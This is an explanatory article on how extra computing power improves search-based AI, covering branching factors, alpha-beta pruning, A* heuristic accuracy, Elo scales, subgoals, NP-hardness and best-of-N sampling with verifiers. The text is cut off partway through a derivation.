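# Does more computing power make an AI smarter? Returns to compute in guided search and the problem of combinatorial explosion

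## Search, combinatorial explosion and ways of measuring a smarter machine

In artificial intelligence, search means solving a problem by examining possible courses of action and choosing one that leads to a good result. Chess programs work this way, as do many route planners and theorem provers. A language model that writes several attempts at a problem and keeps the best one does something loosely similar. A search system can nearly always use more computing power, because it nearly always leaves some possibilities unexamined. It is harder to say how much the extra computing power improves its choices, partly because the possibilities multiply with every step ahead and partly because measuring improvement requires a scale.

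### The search tree

A chess program looks ahead from the current position. Each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. Together these positions form the search tree, and each one is a node. The average number of options at a node is the branching factor, b, and the number of steps the program looks ahead is the depth, d. In two-player games, one step is a ply, a single move by one side.

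If every node has b options, there are b sequences of one step, b × b of two steps, and b^d of d steps. This exponential growth is called combinatorial explosion. The last layer of the tree holds most of the nodes, about 97% of them when b = 35. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, gives chess about 35 options a move and games of about 80 plies, and Go about 250 options and 150 plies. That makes roughly 10^123 possible sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go.

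Claude Shannon had reached a similar figure for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). With about 30 legal moves a side, one move by each player gives around 10^3 possibilities, and forty moves by each player give around 10^120. A machine that checked one sequence every microsecond would need more than 10^106 years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is true but sixteen orders of magnitude too low.) There are far fewer distinct positions, because different orders of moves often reach the same one, but Shannon's estimate of about 10^43 is still far too many to list in a table.

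A chess program has to stop searching at some point and estimate how good the position is. Shannon's example of an estimate adds up the values of the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program applies the estimate to the positions at the bottom of the tree and works back up, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move that leads to +1. An estimate of this kind is a heuristic, and a search becomes a guided search when the program also uses such an estimate to choose which options to examine first or ignore.

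Even a shallow search takes a lot of computation. Looking three moves ahead for each side requires about 10^9 evaluations, or about 16 minutes at Shannon's "very optimistic" rate of one per microsecond. A fourth move for each side would raise that to eleven and a half days, and a fifth to about 32 years.

### How much depth more computing power buys

The same count, read backwards, gives the depth that a machine can afford. If it can examine N positions, then b^d = N and d = ln N / ln b. Multiplying its computing power by k adds

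extra depth = ln k / ln b

Ten times the compute lets a slow machine and a fast one search the same number of extra plies, because the gain depends on the branching factor b and not on the starting budget.

| Branching factor | Extra plies from 2× compute | From 10× | From 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (Go, every move) | 0.13 | 0.42 | 1.3 |
| 35 (chess, every move) | 0.19 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
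| 2 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 17 |

The lower rows describe real chess programs and use the effective branching factor. This is the factor by which computation grows with each extra ply once the program has skipped the positions it can. As Kenneth Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a program that finds one reply refuting a move can drop the move without examining the other replies. These cutoffs never change the result of a search to a given depth. With good move ordering, they reduce the branching factor in chess from between 30 and 40 to about 6.

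To lower the branching factor further, a program has to risk missing good moves. With late move reductions, it searches the few moves that look best to full depth and the rest less deeply. This can bring the factor below 2, according to Regan and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, report a factor of about 1.5 for version 15.1 at depth 50.

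The formula somewhat overstates how deeply these programs search, because they no longer examine every move at each ply of nominal depth. Stockfish discards more than 90% of the available moves, and its developers concede that it misses some short forced mates that a plain search would find at low depth. The 5.7 plies in the bottom row are therefore worth less than 5.7 plies of complete search. How much playing strength they add has to be measured by experiment.

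The branching factor is also ambiguous. Stockfish's developers compute it as the d-th root of all nodes searched to depth d, which averages over the whole search, but the formula requires the factor by which the next ply multiplies the node count. The two can differ a good deal. In *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the same project, Stockfish 17 searched about 631,000 nodes to reach depth 20 from the starting position and 6.3 million to reach depth 30. The averaged factor at depth 30 is about 1.7, but the tenfold increase in nodes from depth 20 to depth 30 implies a factor of only about 1.26 per ply. This is a single search from a single position, so the exact values deserve little weight.

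### Kinds of extra compute

"More computing power" can mean several things, including a faster machine or a longer run on the same machine. For a search program, the two are equivalent here because a machine ten times as fast and a run ten times as long both let it examine ten times as many nodes. The faster machine does so without making the user wait longer for the answer.

Adding processors is less straightforward, because a search uses results from one branch to decide which others to skip, and processors that start on many branches at once do some work that a single processor would have avoided. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish gained 179 points of Elo rating (the chess scale explained below) when it ran on eight threads instead of one, about 82% of the 218 points it gained when a single thread had eight times as long to think. AlphaGo running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176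 graphics processors won 77% of its games against the version running on 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors.

Processors can also work on separate attempts at the same problem without communicating. This is easy to arrange on any number of machines, but no attempt searches deeper than it would on its own. The benefit depends on the attempts differing and on a verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, that can pick out a good answer.

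All of this is inference compute, which a system uses while working on a particular problem. Training compute is used beforehand to build the system, and in guided search it produces a better guide. AlphaGo had two main trained parts: a policy network, which proposes promising moves and so narrows the tree, and a value network, which predicts the winner from a position and so lets the search stop early. Without any search, the strongest policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games for every move. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many simulated games played by that policy network, and took one 15,000th of the computation.

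More inference compute raises k in the formula above, while training lowers b or improves the estimates at the bottom of the tree. The two also trade off against each other. Silver and colleagues found that larger policy networks predicted expert moves more accurately but took longer to evaluate, which leaves time to search fewer nodes.

### Elo ratings, logarithmic returns and power laws

To say how much smarter a machine has become, one needs a unit. Chess has used the Elo rating for decades. If one player's rating is x points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points (a win counting 1 and a draw ½) is

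p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 just under 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's. For a lead of x rating points, the odds are 10^(x/400), so every additional 400 points multiplies them by ten.

Two kinds of growth come up constantly in work on computing power. Returns are logarithmic if each doubling of compute *adds* the same amount to performance, and they follow a power law if each doubling *multiplies* performance by the same factor. These sound like rival findings, and the second sounds much the better one. Yet one set of results can show both. The long-run records of computer chess give about 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Suppose that rate holds, and let the improved program play its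 original self:

| Compute | Rating gain | Odds against the original | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10× | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100× | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000× | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

The three measures describe the same game results, but the returns to compute follow a different pattern in each. In the rating column, returns are logarithmic. In the odds column, they follow a power law, with odds growing as compute to the power 242/400, or about 0.6. In the last column, returns shrink at every step, from 30 percentage points to 14 to about 4.

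Returns that follow a power law can still be small. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord described a relationship in AI scaling under which halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That is a power law with an exponent of about −0.05, so doubling the compute removes about 3% of the error.

### Whether any scale is the natural one

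The computer scientist Ed Felten argued against runaway growth in machine intelligence by noting that chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in a straight line while their inputs grew exponentially. Some readers objected to the choice of scale, saying that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Felten answered them in January 2018 in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

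Felten accepted that exponentiating any measure that grows linearly makes its growth exponential, and that taking logarithms does the reverse. Exponentiating Elo, for example, gives a rating he called "ExpElo", which predicts results from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference and makes identical predictions. He therefore asked which scale is the more natural measure of skill, and chose Elo because its use was established. Arpad Elo proposed the system long before the debate about AI progress, chess officials adopted it, and the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly, 200 points apart.

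This argument seems fairly weak. It shows that chess players find equal steps of Elo convenient for sorting one another, but it doesn't settle whether equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence. ExpElo also has a mathematical advantage. Gregory Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that strengths on the exponential version have a true zero (a player who always loses) and meaningful multiples, since doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. Elo has neither. Sami Liedes, a reader of Felten's post, argued that only the ordering of players is real, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess" but answered that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. Another reader doubted even that, arguing that scoring 75% on a mathematics test when a classmate scores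 50% hardly makes someone 50% better at mathematics.

Felten also points out that chess has a best possible player, so ratings have a ceiling however they are rescaled. Suppose a program errs on 1% of its moves and a game lasts fifty moves. It then plays perfectly in about half its games and scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so its rating is at most about 200 points below a perfect player's. Felten cited Regan's estimate of a ceiling near 3600. The best programs were already at 3400 to 3500, and Felten expected ratings to flatten within a few years.

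Later Elo ratings are hard to interpret. Stockfish 15.1, from December 2022, was rated above 4000 on some lists, but Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are not comparable. They also report that top engines of similar strength now draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, which is roughly what we would expect if play were near a ceiling. Draws reduce rating differences. In the developers' example, a convincing victory with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws amounts to only about 60 Elo points. The choice of openings matters as much. In *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points when games began from positions favouring one side and by 72 when they began from ordinary ones, with the same thinking time. A flattening curve of Elo against compute may therefore reflect drawn games as well as any weakening in the returns to search.

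Outside games, the units are even less well defined. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts Elo among the clear measures whose units come from the activity itself, even if winning at chess is rarely what people ultimately care about. Most AI benchmarks give a percentage score on a collection of tasks, so whoever chose the tasks has in effect decided how much improvement each point represents. On a benchmark of 300 mathematics problems, a gain of 20 percentage points could reflect a broad advance in ability or one new skill that let the model solve 60 similar problems.

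Lewis sees the dispute over Elo and ExpElo in the best-known charts of AI progress too. One, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmark scores and rises roughly in a straight line. Another, from the evaluation group METR, plots the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and it rises exponentially. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same thing with a transformed axis. It would be odd to take METR's hours as a direct measure of capability, because the update from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which managed 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, which managed 719, would then be a greater advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis does not think the straight line is the true one either, since its even steps come from the statistical model behind the index.

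Some claims hold whatever scale is used. We can still say which of two systems is better, whether a system can do a given task, and how much compute a weaker system needs to match a stronger one. Stockfish's developers use the last of these, which they call "equivalent time odds", and it does not depend on how Elo is defined. In games with a base time of ten seconds a side, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it. With sixty seconds, the developers estimate that it would need about sixteen times as long, extrapolating from handicaps of up to eightfold. So even this measure varies for the same two programs, depending on how much time the stronger one has.

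## Theory: how far a good guide reduces the cost of search

If multiplying compute by k adds ln k / ln b steps of depth, a guide that lowers b makes every later increase in compute add more depth. A sufficiently accurate guide can even stop the required compute from growing exponentially with depth. Computer scientists have worked out how accurate that guide must be, mostly by studying alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs use, and A*, which finds shortest routes through maps, puzzles and plans.

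### Alpha-beta pruning

In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, worth +1, −7 and −6, and Black has three replies to each. A plain search evaluates all nine final positions. A program with alpha-beta pruning also evaluates all three replies to the first move, and finds that White can secure +1. If the first reply it tries to the second move leaves White with −7, it can skip the other two, because White would get −7 or less from this move and can already get +1. If it also tries the −6 reply first under the third move, it finishes after five evaluations. Had it taken White's moves in the order −7, −6, +1, it would have needed all nine.

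The saving grows with depth. To prove that White can secure at least some value, a program needs one good move at each of White's turns, but it must cover every reply by Black. To prove that White cannot secure more, it needs one good reply at each of Black's turns and must cover every move by White. Only every second ply branches in either proof, so for an even depth d each proof has b^(d/2) final positions. The two proofs share a single line of play, which makes the total

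2b^(d/2) − 1

or five when b = 3 and d = 2. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore established that no search of a uniform tree to a fixed depth can manage with fewer, as Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) recount in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* For chess at eight plies, the count falls from about 2.3 × 10^12 positions to 3 million. The effective branching factor falls from 35 to its square root, 5.9, and the program can look twice as far ahead with the same computation.

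That is the best case, in which the program always tries a refuting move first if there is one. The program needs a good heuristic to come close to this. For moves in random order, a formula in *Heuristic Search Theory* (Pearl, 1981) gives an effective branching factor of about 13 when b = 35. So in chess, the pruning rule alone reduces the branching factor from 35 to 13, and good guidance reduces it further to 6.

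Programs had nearly exhausted this source of improvement by the 1990s. Plaat and colleagues measured how often the first move tried produced the cutoff, at nodes where one occurred, in tournament programs for chess, Othello and checkers. The rate was more than 90% at nodes that the programs searched deeply. Near the bottom of the tree, it was about 90% for chess and checkers and 75% for Othello. According to published figures, the search trees of four chess programs were between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum size. At an effective branching factor of 6, removing a twofold excess lets a program search only about 0.4 of a ply deeper.

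A program can sometimes search less than the formula's minimum, because real games are not uniform trees. If it recognises a position it has already reached by another order of moves, it can reuse its earlier result. At nine plies, this shrank the minimal chess tree by a factor of four. A program could save more by choosing, among several moves that refute the same mistake, the one that takes the least work to check. Plaat and colleagues could not compute the true minimum but showed that it is significantly smaller than the usual minimum.

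### How A* works

In a puzzle or a route-finding problem there is no opponent, and the program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, preferably the shortest. A* is the standard method. For each node n it adds two numbers:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the cost still to go. On a road map, h could be the straight-line distance to the destination. A* keeps a list of nodes it has reached but not yet examined. It repeatedly takes the node with the lowest f and adds that node's neighbours to the list, and it stops when the node it takes is a goal.

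If h never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* returns a shortest route, but this guarantee also makes the search slow. Suppose the shortest route has length 11. Any node whose f is below 11 might lie on a shorter route, so A* has to examine every such node before it stops. With a perfect heuristic there are none, and A* can go straight to the goal. With h = 0, it examines every node nearer to the start than the goal is, which in a tree means about b^d nodes.

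### How accurate the guide must be

Ira Pohl studied the ground between these extremes. Pohl (1969), in *Some Results on a Formal Theory of Heuristic Search*, took a binary tree with a single goal d steps from the root and let the heuristic be wrong by up to e steps in either direction, with the errors placed as harmfully as possible. A* then examines at most

1 + 2^e × d

nodes. Each step away from the right path adds two to the true total, one for the step and one for the way back. Errors of e steps in favour of the wrong nodes and e steps against the right ones can hide this for e levels. The program therefore explores e levels below each wrong turning and then gives up on it. The cost is linear in the distance to the goal and exponential in the error, so every extra step of error roughly doubles it.

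The formula also gives a reason for counting the path cost so far. A search that follows h alone may examine up to 1 + 2^(2e−1) × d nodes, because it does not penalise detours for their length.

Gaschnig (1977), in *Exactly How Good Are Heuristics?*, extended the analysis to errors that grow with the logarithm of the distance. Search effort is then polynomial, since substituting e = log₂ d into Pohl's formula gives 1 + d². If the error is instead a fixed share of the distance, the effort is exponential again. Both Pohl and Gaschnig assumed the worst placement of errors, which could have made their results too pessimistic, but Pearl reports that much the same boundaries hold on average when the errors are random. The average effort stays polynomial only if typical errors grow no faster than the logarithm of the distance. It is exponential if, at every node, the chance that the relative error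 exceeds some fixed amount is greater than 1/b.

The table applies Pohl's formula to three kinds of error. The column for search without a guide gives his average for examining the tree level by level.

| Steps to the goal (d) | No guide | Error up to 2 steps | Error up to log₂ d | Error up to d/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98,000 | 65 | 257 | 257 |
| 32 | 6.4 billion | 129 | 1,025 | 8,193 |
| 64 | 2.8 × 10^19 | 257 | 4,097 | 4.2 million |
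| Effect of doubling compute | 1 more step | 2 × the distance | 1.4 × the distance | nearly 4 more steps |

The last row matters most for returns to compute. Without a guide, or with one whose errors are proportional to the distance, doubling the compute adds a fixed number of steps, so returns in depth are logarithmic. With constant or logarithmic errors, doubling the compute multiplies the distance the search can cover, and returns follow a power law. A guide with proportional errors still cuts the search from 10^19 nodes to a few million, but the number of nodes continues to grow exponentially with distance.

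Proportional errors are probably the most realistic of the three. Pearl notes that estimates often improve as the search approaches the goal, and a straight-line distance on a road map tends to be off by a percentage rather than a fixed number of miles.

### When there is more than one solution

All of these results assume a tree with one goal. Most real problems have many solutions, and each good solution attracts some of the search. Dinh, Dinh and colleagues (2012), in *The Time Complexity of A\*, with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces*, allowed for this. Suppose the heuristic never overestimates and falls short of the true remaining distance by at most a fraction ε. They proved that A* examines at most

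2b^(εd) + d × N

nodes, where N is the number of solutions whose length is less than 1 + ε times the shortest. With ten options at each step, a shortest solution of twelve steps and a guide that is at most 25% too low, the first term is 2,000, against 10^12 sequences for blind search. The second term depends on the problem. If there are few near-optimal solutions, the effective branching factor falls from b to about b^ε. If they are overwhelmingly numerous, A* may do nearly as much work as brute force, however good the heuristic.

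To test the prediction, Dinh and colleagues used the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. A fast approximation method for this problem produces estimates whose accuracy can be adjusted. For most instances, the logarithm of the number of nodes examined rose almost linearly with the error, as the formula predicts. They saw this for errors between 50% and 100%, so the fit is weak evidence about how very accurate guides behave.

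The result conflicts with an earlier analysis by Richard Korf and Michael Reid, who concluded that a heuristic reduces the effective depth of a search but does not change its branching factor, b. A guide that saves five levels reduces the work by a factor of b^5, but the next doubling of compute adds no more depth than it did before. Lowering the branching factor increases the depth gained from every later doubling. Dinh and colleagues trace the disagreement to Korf and Reid's assumption about how heuristic values are distributed deep in the tree, which fails if the estimates grow even roughly in proportion to the true distance. Both conclusions seem to be possible, for different guides.

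A guide that sometimes overestimates can be worse than no guide. *On the Value of Good Advice* (Dinh, Russell and Su, 2007) gives a contrived case in which every estimate is within a fraction ε of the truth and A* still examines at least b^((1+ε)d−2) nodes. All the near-optimal solutions lie below one node whose estimate is too high, so A* searches everywhere else first. With ε = 0.1 and a solution 100 steps away, the exponent is 108, while a level-by-level search would stop at depth 100. When solutions fall at random in the tree, overestimates roughly double the exponent, from εd to 2εd, which is a large penalty but still far better than blind search when ε is small.

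### An almost perfect guide that barely helps

Pohl's analysis treats the problem space as a tree, which he called a major defect because "problem spaces are ordinarily not trees". *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2007) showed how much this can matter. Its main example is Gripper, a standard test for planning programs, in which a robot with two arms must carry balls from one room to another. At each step the robot can pick up a ball, put one down or move to the other room.

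With four balls, the shortest plan takes eleven steps: pick up two, cross, put both down, go back and do the same again. We can count the possible states by the number of balls in the robot's hands:

- With no ball in hand, each of the four balls is in one of two rooms, which gives 2^4 = 16 arrangements.
- With one ball in hand, there are 4 balls, 2 arms and 2^3 places for the rest, which gives 64.
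- With two balls in hand, there are 4 × 3 ways to fill the arms and 2^2 places for the rest, which gives 48.

That makes 128 arrangements, and the robot can be in either room, so there are 256 states.

With a heuristic that is one step too low but otherwise perfect, A* must examine 125 of the 256 states, because there are many shortest plans. The robot can take the balls in any order and any pairing, and hold each in either hand. Together, these plans pass through all but two of the 128 states in which each room has an even number of balls, counting a ball in the robot's hands as being in the robot's room. The two exceptions have all the balls in one room and the robot in the other. Every state on a shortest plan has a true total of 11 steps, which the heuristic lowers to 10, so A* can't rule out a ten-step plan through it and must examine it. A* does not need to examine the goal, which leaves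 128 − 2 − 1 = 125 states.

The best plans through states with an odd number of balls in each room take 13 steps. If the heuristic underestimates by two steps, their estimated length falls to 11, and A* still doesn't have to examine those states. If it underestimates by three, the estimate falls to 10, and A* must examine 246 of the 256 states. A search without any heuristic could also skip the other ten, which are all at least 11 steps from the start, so a heuristic that is off by only three steps doesn't reduce the number of states examined.

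Larger tasks follow the same pattern. With sixteen balls, the shortest plan takes 47 steps, and a heuristic that underestimates the distance to the goal by one step still leaves 5,046,269 of about 10 million states to examine. Pohl's formula for a binary tree gives 95 nodes for the same error and distance. His tree has one path to one goal, so the program has to find 47 right steps and reject a few wrong turns. In Gripper, about half the states lie on a shortest plan, and a heuristic can't prune those.

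Helmert and Röger proved similar results for two planning tests besides Gripper. In one, an elevator has to collect passengers from different floors. Once the heuristic is four steps too low, the share of states that A* can skip approaches zero as the building grows. In the other, a robot arm rearranges towers of blocks. With a heuristic error of one step, A* must examine more than 2.6 million states to move the top block of a fourteen-block tower to the bottom.

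The result applies to a program that must return a provably shortest plan and has only the heuristic to exclude states. Nearly all of A*'s work in Gripper goes into the proof. In Helmert and Röger's words, the difficulty "lies in proving that no shorter plan exists". The same heuristic works very well for finding a plan. If it is one step too low everywhere except at the goal, it still ranks states by their true distance. A program that always moves to the neighbour with the lowest estimate would solve the four-ball task in eleven steps and the sixteen-ball task in 47.

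### Accepting a good enough answer

One way to avoid the explosion is therefore to stop requiring proof that a solution is optimal. Satisficing planners do this, and they can be much faster than optimal planners on Gripper and similar tests. Greedy search goes furthest, ranking nodes by h alone. Weighted A*, another of Pohl's ideas, keeps a weaker guarantee of solution quality. It ranks nodes by g(n) + w × h(n), where w is greater than 1, so it favours nodes that appear close to the goal.

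If h never overestimates, the solution costs at most w times the optimum. Ruml gives a short proof in *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*. When the program returns a solution, some node p on a shortest route is still on the list. The program chose the solution ahead of p, so the solution costs no more than g(p) + w × h(p). That is at most w × (g(p) + h(p)), and g(p) + h(p) is at most the cost of the shortest route. With w = 1.5, for example, the program may return a 16-step plan when the best has 11 steps, but never a 17-step one.

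The proof limits the cost of the solution but not the time needed to find it. Greedy search is fast if the heuristic value usually falls as the program gets closer to the goal. But if the program enters a region where every exit looks worse than where it already is, it must examine the whole region before leaving. Ruml reports that on a sliding-tile puzzle, greedy search examined about 800 nodes when all moves cost the same and about 93,000 under one scheme of unequal costs. Ruml still regards suboptimal search as the practical answer to Helmert and Röger's result.

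### Removing symmetries

A program can also keep the guarantee of a shortest plan and search fewer states by treating equivalent states as one. In Gripper it doesn't matter which ball is which, only how many balls are in each room, how many the robot is holding and where the robot is. With n balls, this leaves 6n states, so the four-ball task shrinks from 256 states to 24 and the sixteen-ball task from about 10 million to 96. Even blind search can handle that, and Helmert and Röger note that exploiting this equivalence makes Gripper tasks of any size solvable in low-order polynomial time.

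This works only if the problem has interchangeable parts and a program or person notices them. If the balls had different destinations, most of the saving would disappear. Helmert and Röger wrote in 2007 that there were still few clean, general methods for exploiting symmetry in planning. Ruml describes detecting symmetries as only fixing errors in how someone modelled the problem. That seems fair for Gripper, where there was no good reason to name each ball. But choosing a better description is also a way of being smarter about a problem, and here it saves far more than any improvement to the heuristic could.

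### Splitting a problem into subgoals

Suppose a solution takes twelve steps, with ten options at each step. A blind search has 10^12 possible sequences to try. Given three waypoints spaced three steps apart, the program can instead solve four short problems of 10^3 sequences each, or 4 × 10^3 in total. In general, splitting a problem of d steps, with b options at each step, into m equal parts reduces the number of sequences from b^d to m × b^(d/m). If the parts stay the same length L as the problem grows, the number is (d/L) × b^L, which is linear in d. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves this kind of reduction from exponential to linear for programs that first solve a simplified version of a problem and then fill in the details.

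Nearly all the saving comes from knowing the waypoints. There are a thousand places three steps from the start, and a program that can't tell which one is the waypoint has to continue from all of them. By the fourth part, it is back to 10^12 sequences. Searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet requires no waypoint and examines about 2 × 10^6 sequences here. But this method needs a known goal and a way to work backwards from it, and it divides the problem only once.

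Bacchus and Yang explain in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that the method works best if a program can turn every solution of the simplified problem into a full solution without going back to choose another, but that problems often fail to meet this condition in practice. For example, if a travel plan goes through an airport and the flight is full, the program has wasted the computation spent on that plan and has to start on a different outline. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* also acknowledges that its assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general, though its method succeeds on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

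Subgoals can also interfere with each other. A natural way to solve Rubik's Cube is to put the small cubes into place one at a time, but placing the later ones generally disturbs the earlier ones. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, used the cube as an example of a problem on which all the standard general methods fail. At a million twists a second, brute force would take an average of 700,000 years. Korf also tested four plausible heuristics on the simpler 2 × 2 × 2 cube, which has 3,674,160 states, and found that none had any positive correlation with the true distance to the goal. The states that looked closest to being solved were further away than average.

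Korf solved this by searching in advance for macros, fixed sequences of moves that may temporarily disturb the finished pieces but restore them and place one more. The program stores the macros in a table with one column for each subgoal, then solves any scrambled cube by applying one macro from each column, with no further search. The table is small because the number of macros is the sum of the column sizes, while the number of states is their product. Finding all the macros takes about as much computation as solving a single instance without them, so the method saves computation once the program has several cubes to solve. However, the solutions are longer, at worst the optimal length multiplied by the number of subgoals.

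Some problems have subgoals that are easy to reach without special preparation. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, define a measure of problems called width and give a blind search whose running time grows exponentially with width. Many standard planning tests have a small width when the goal is a single fact, such as one package being at one address. The program can then achieve a longer list of goals one by one. This suggests that much of the apparent explosion in those tests comes from combining many easy goals. Achieving goals one by one doesn't help when they conflict, as they do in Rubik's Cube.

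### What NP-hardness does and does not assert

All these escapes depend on structure in the problem, and complexity theory gives reason to think that not every problem has it. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed answer in a time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving every instance of it would also give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists expect that none exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

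If the conjecture is true, no program can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time. That includes programs nobody has thought of yet, which explains the conjecture's appeal in arguments about the limits of superintelligence. It also limits how accurate a fast guide can be. Helmert and Röger point out that for the planning tests that are NP-hard to solve optimally, a fast heuristic with a constant error would imply P = NP. The lecture slides *Automated Planning* apply similar reasoning to planning in general, which belongs to a class thought to be harder still. A program that could always compute the exact distance to the goal quickly could also solve any planning problem quickly, by moving closer to the goal at each step.

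But NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances as problems grow without limit. It does not imply that a typical instance, or any particular one, is hard. It is also compatible with very different rates of exponential growth. A method that takes 1.001^n steps needs only about 22,000 steps for a problem of size 10,000, and each doubling of compute lets it handle problems about 693 units larger. A method that takes 2^n steps gains one unit from each doubling.

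It also applies to exact answers, and approximate ones may take much less computation to find. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time method can get within any fixed percentage of the best value. Finding the shortest solution to a large sliding-tile puzzle is also NP-hard, but Dinh and colleagues cite a quick method whose solutions are at most 19 times as long as the shortest. For some problems, though, even getting within a certain factor of the optimum is NP-hard.

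Gripper, by contrast, is an easy problem. A*'s search grows exponentially because it treats identical balls as different, and a better description of the problem removes that exponential growth. If P ≠ NP, no change of method or description will make every instance of an NP-hard problem easy, but a change may still make the instances that people need to solve easy.

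## Theory: generating many candidates and choosing one

A computer can check an answer to a problem in NP quickly even when it has no quick way to find one. One simple way to use extra computing power is therefore to generate many candidate answers, check each one and keep one that passes. This method needs no search tree or estimate of the distance to a goal. Its returns depend on how often a candidate is correct and how reliably the check identifies correct ones.

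### Repeated attempts at one problem

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the coverage, the chance that at least one is right, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, ten attempts give a coverage of 9.6%, 100 give 63% and 1,000 give 99.996%. Another attempt helps only if all k before it failed, so it adds p(1 − p)^k to coverage, a gain that shrinks geometrically as k grows. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) solve the coverage formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a given coverage. For small p, reducing the chance of total failure to δ takes about ln(1/δ) / p attempts. At p = 1%, this is 69 attempts for a 50% chance of success, 299 for 95% and 688 for 99.9%. Halving p roughly doubles these numbers.

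The benefit of generating more candidates depends heavily on how independent they are. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, its attempts will all fail, and the 500th adds almost nothing to the first.

### Checking whole solutions and checking steps

Long solutions tend to have a low p because every step has to be right. If each step succeeds with probability q, a solution of L steps succeeds with probability q^L. At 90% reliability per step, a 50-step solution takes about 194 tries on average to get right. At 99%, it takes fewer than two.

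If a verifier can judge individual steps, the system can instead redo a wrong step immediately and continue from the last correct one. On average, this takes 1/q tries per step and L/q steps in all. The table gives the average number of steps a system generates to reach a correct 50-step solution, assuming a perfect verifier.

| Method | 90% reliable steps | 99% reliable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Check finished solutions only | 9,700 | 83 |
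| Stop at the first error and start again | 1,930 | 65 |
| Redo only the wrong step | 56 | 51 |

When each step is 90% reliable, noticing errors early cuts the work by a factor of five, and keeping the correct steps cuts it by a further factor of about 35. The gap is far wider for a 100-step solution, which takes about 37,600 whole attempts without either method and 111 steps with both.

Generating whole attempts is like searching a tree with an effective branching factor of 1/q, where q is the reliability of each step. At 90% reliability, this factor is 1.11, and each doubling of the number of attempts lets the system find solutions about 6.6 steps longer. At 99% reliability, each doubling adds about 69 steps. Training that makes each step more reliable can therefore help more than making 100 times as many attempts, and it also increases the number of steps gained from each later doubling.

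The step-level verifier does not have to be perfect. Suppose it accepts every right step and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. An accepted step is then right with probability 0.9 / 0.91, or 98.9%, which raises the share of finished solutions that are right from 0.5% to 58%. This takes only about 55 generated steps per solution, plus the checks.

But checking candidates can take a lot of compute. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) compares outcome reward models, which score a complete solution, with process reward models, which score each step. Under a fixed budget, finer checking leaves less compute for generating candidates. Finer checking is also harder, because a line of a proof can be valid and still lead nowhere. A useful step-level verifier therefore has to judge whether an unfinished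 solution is on the way to a finished one. That makes it a heuristic in the sense of the previous section, and its errors matter for the same reasons.

### The best of N draws

Many tasks have better and worse answers instead of right and wrong ones. A system can still draw N candidates and keep the best, but even with a perfect judge there is a limit on how fast the result improves as N grows.

Call the qualities of the candidates X₁ to X_N and the highest of them M. For any positive number t,

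e^(t × E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ E[e^(tX₁)] + … + E[e^(tX_N)] = N × m(t)

where E is the expected value and m(t) is the expected value of e^(tX) for a single draw. The first inequality is Jensen's, which for exponentials means that the average of e^x is at least e to the average of x. The second holds because the largest of N positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N + ln m(t)) / t

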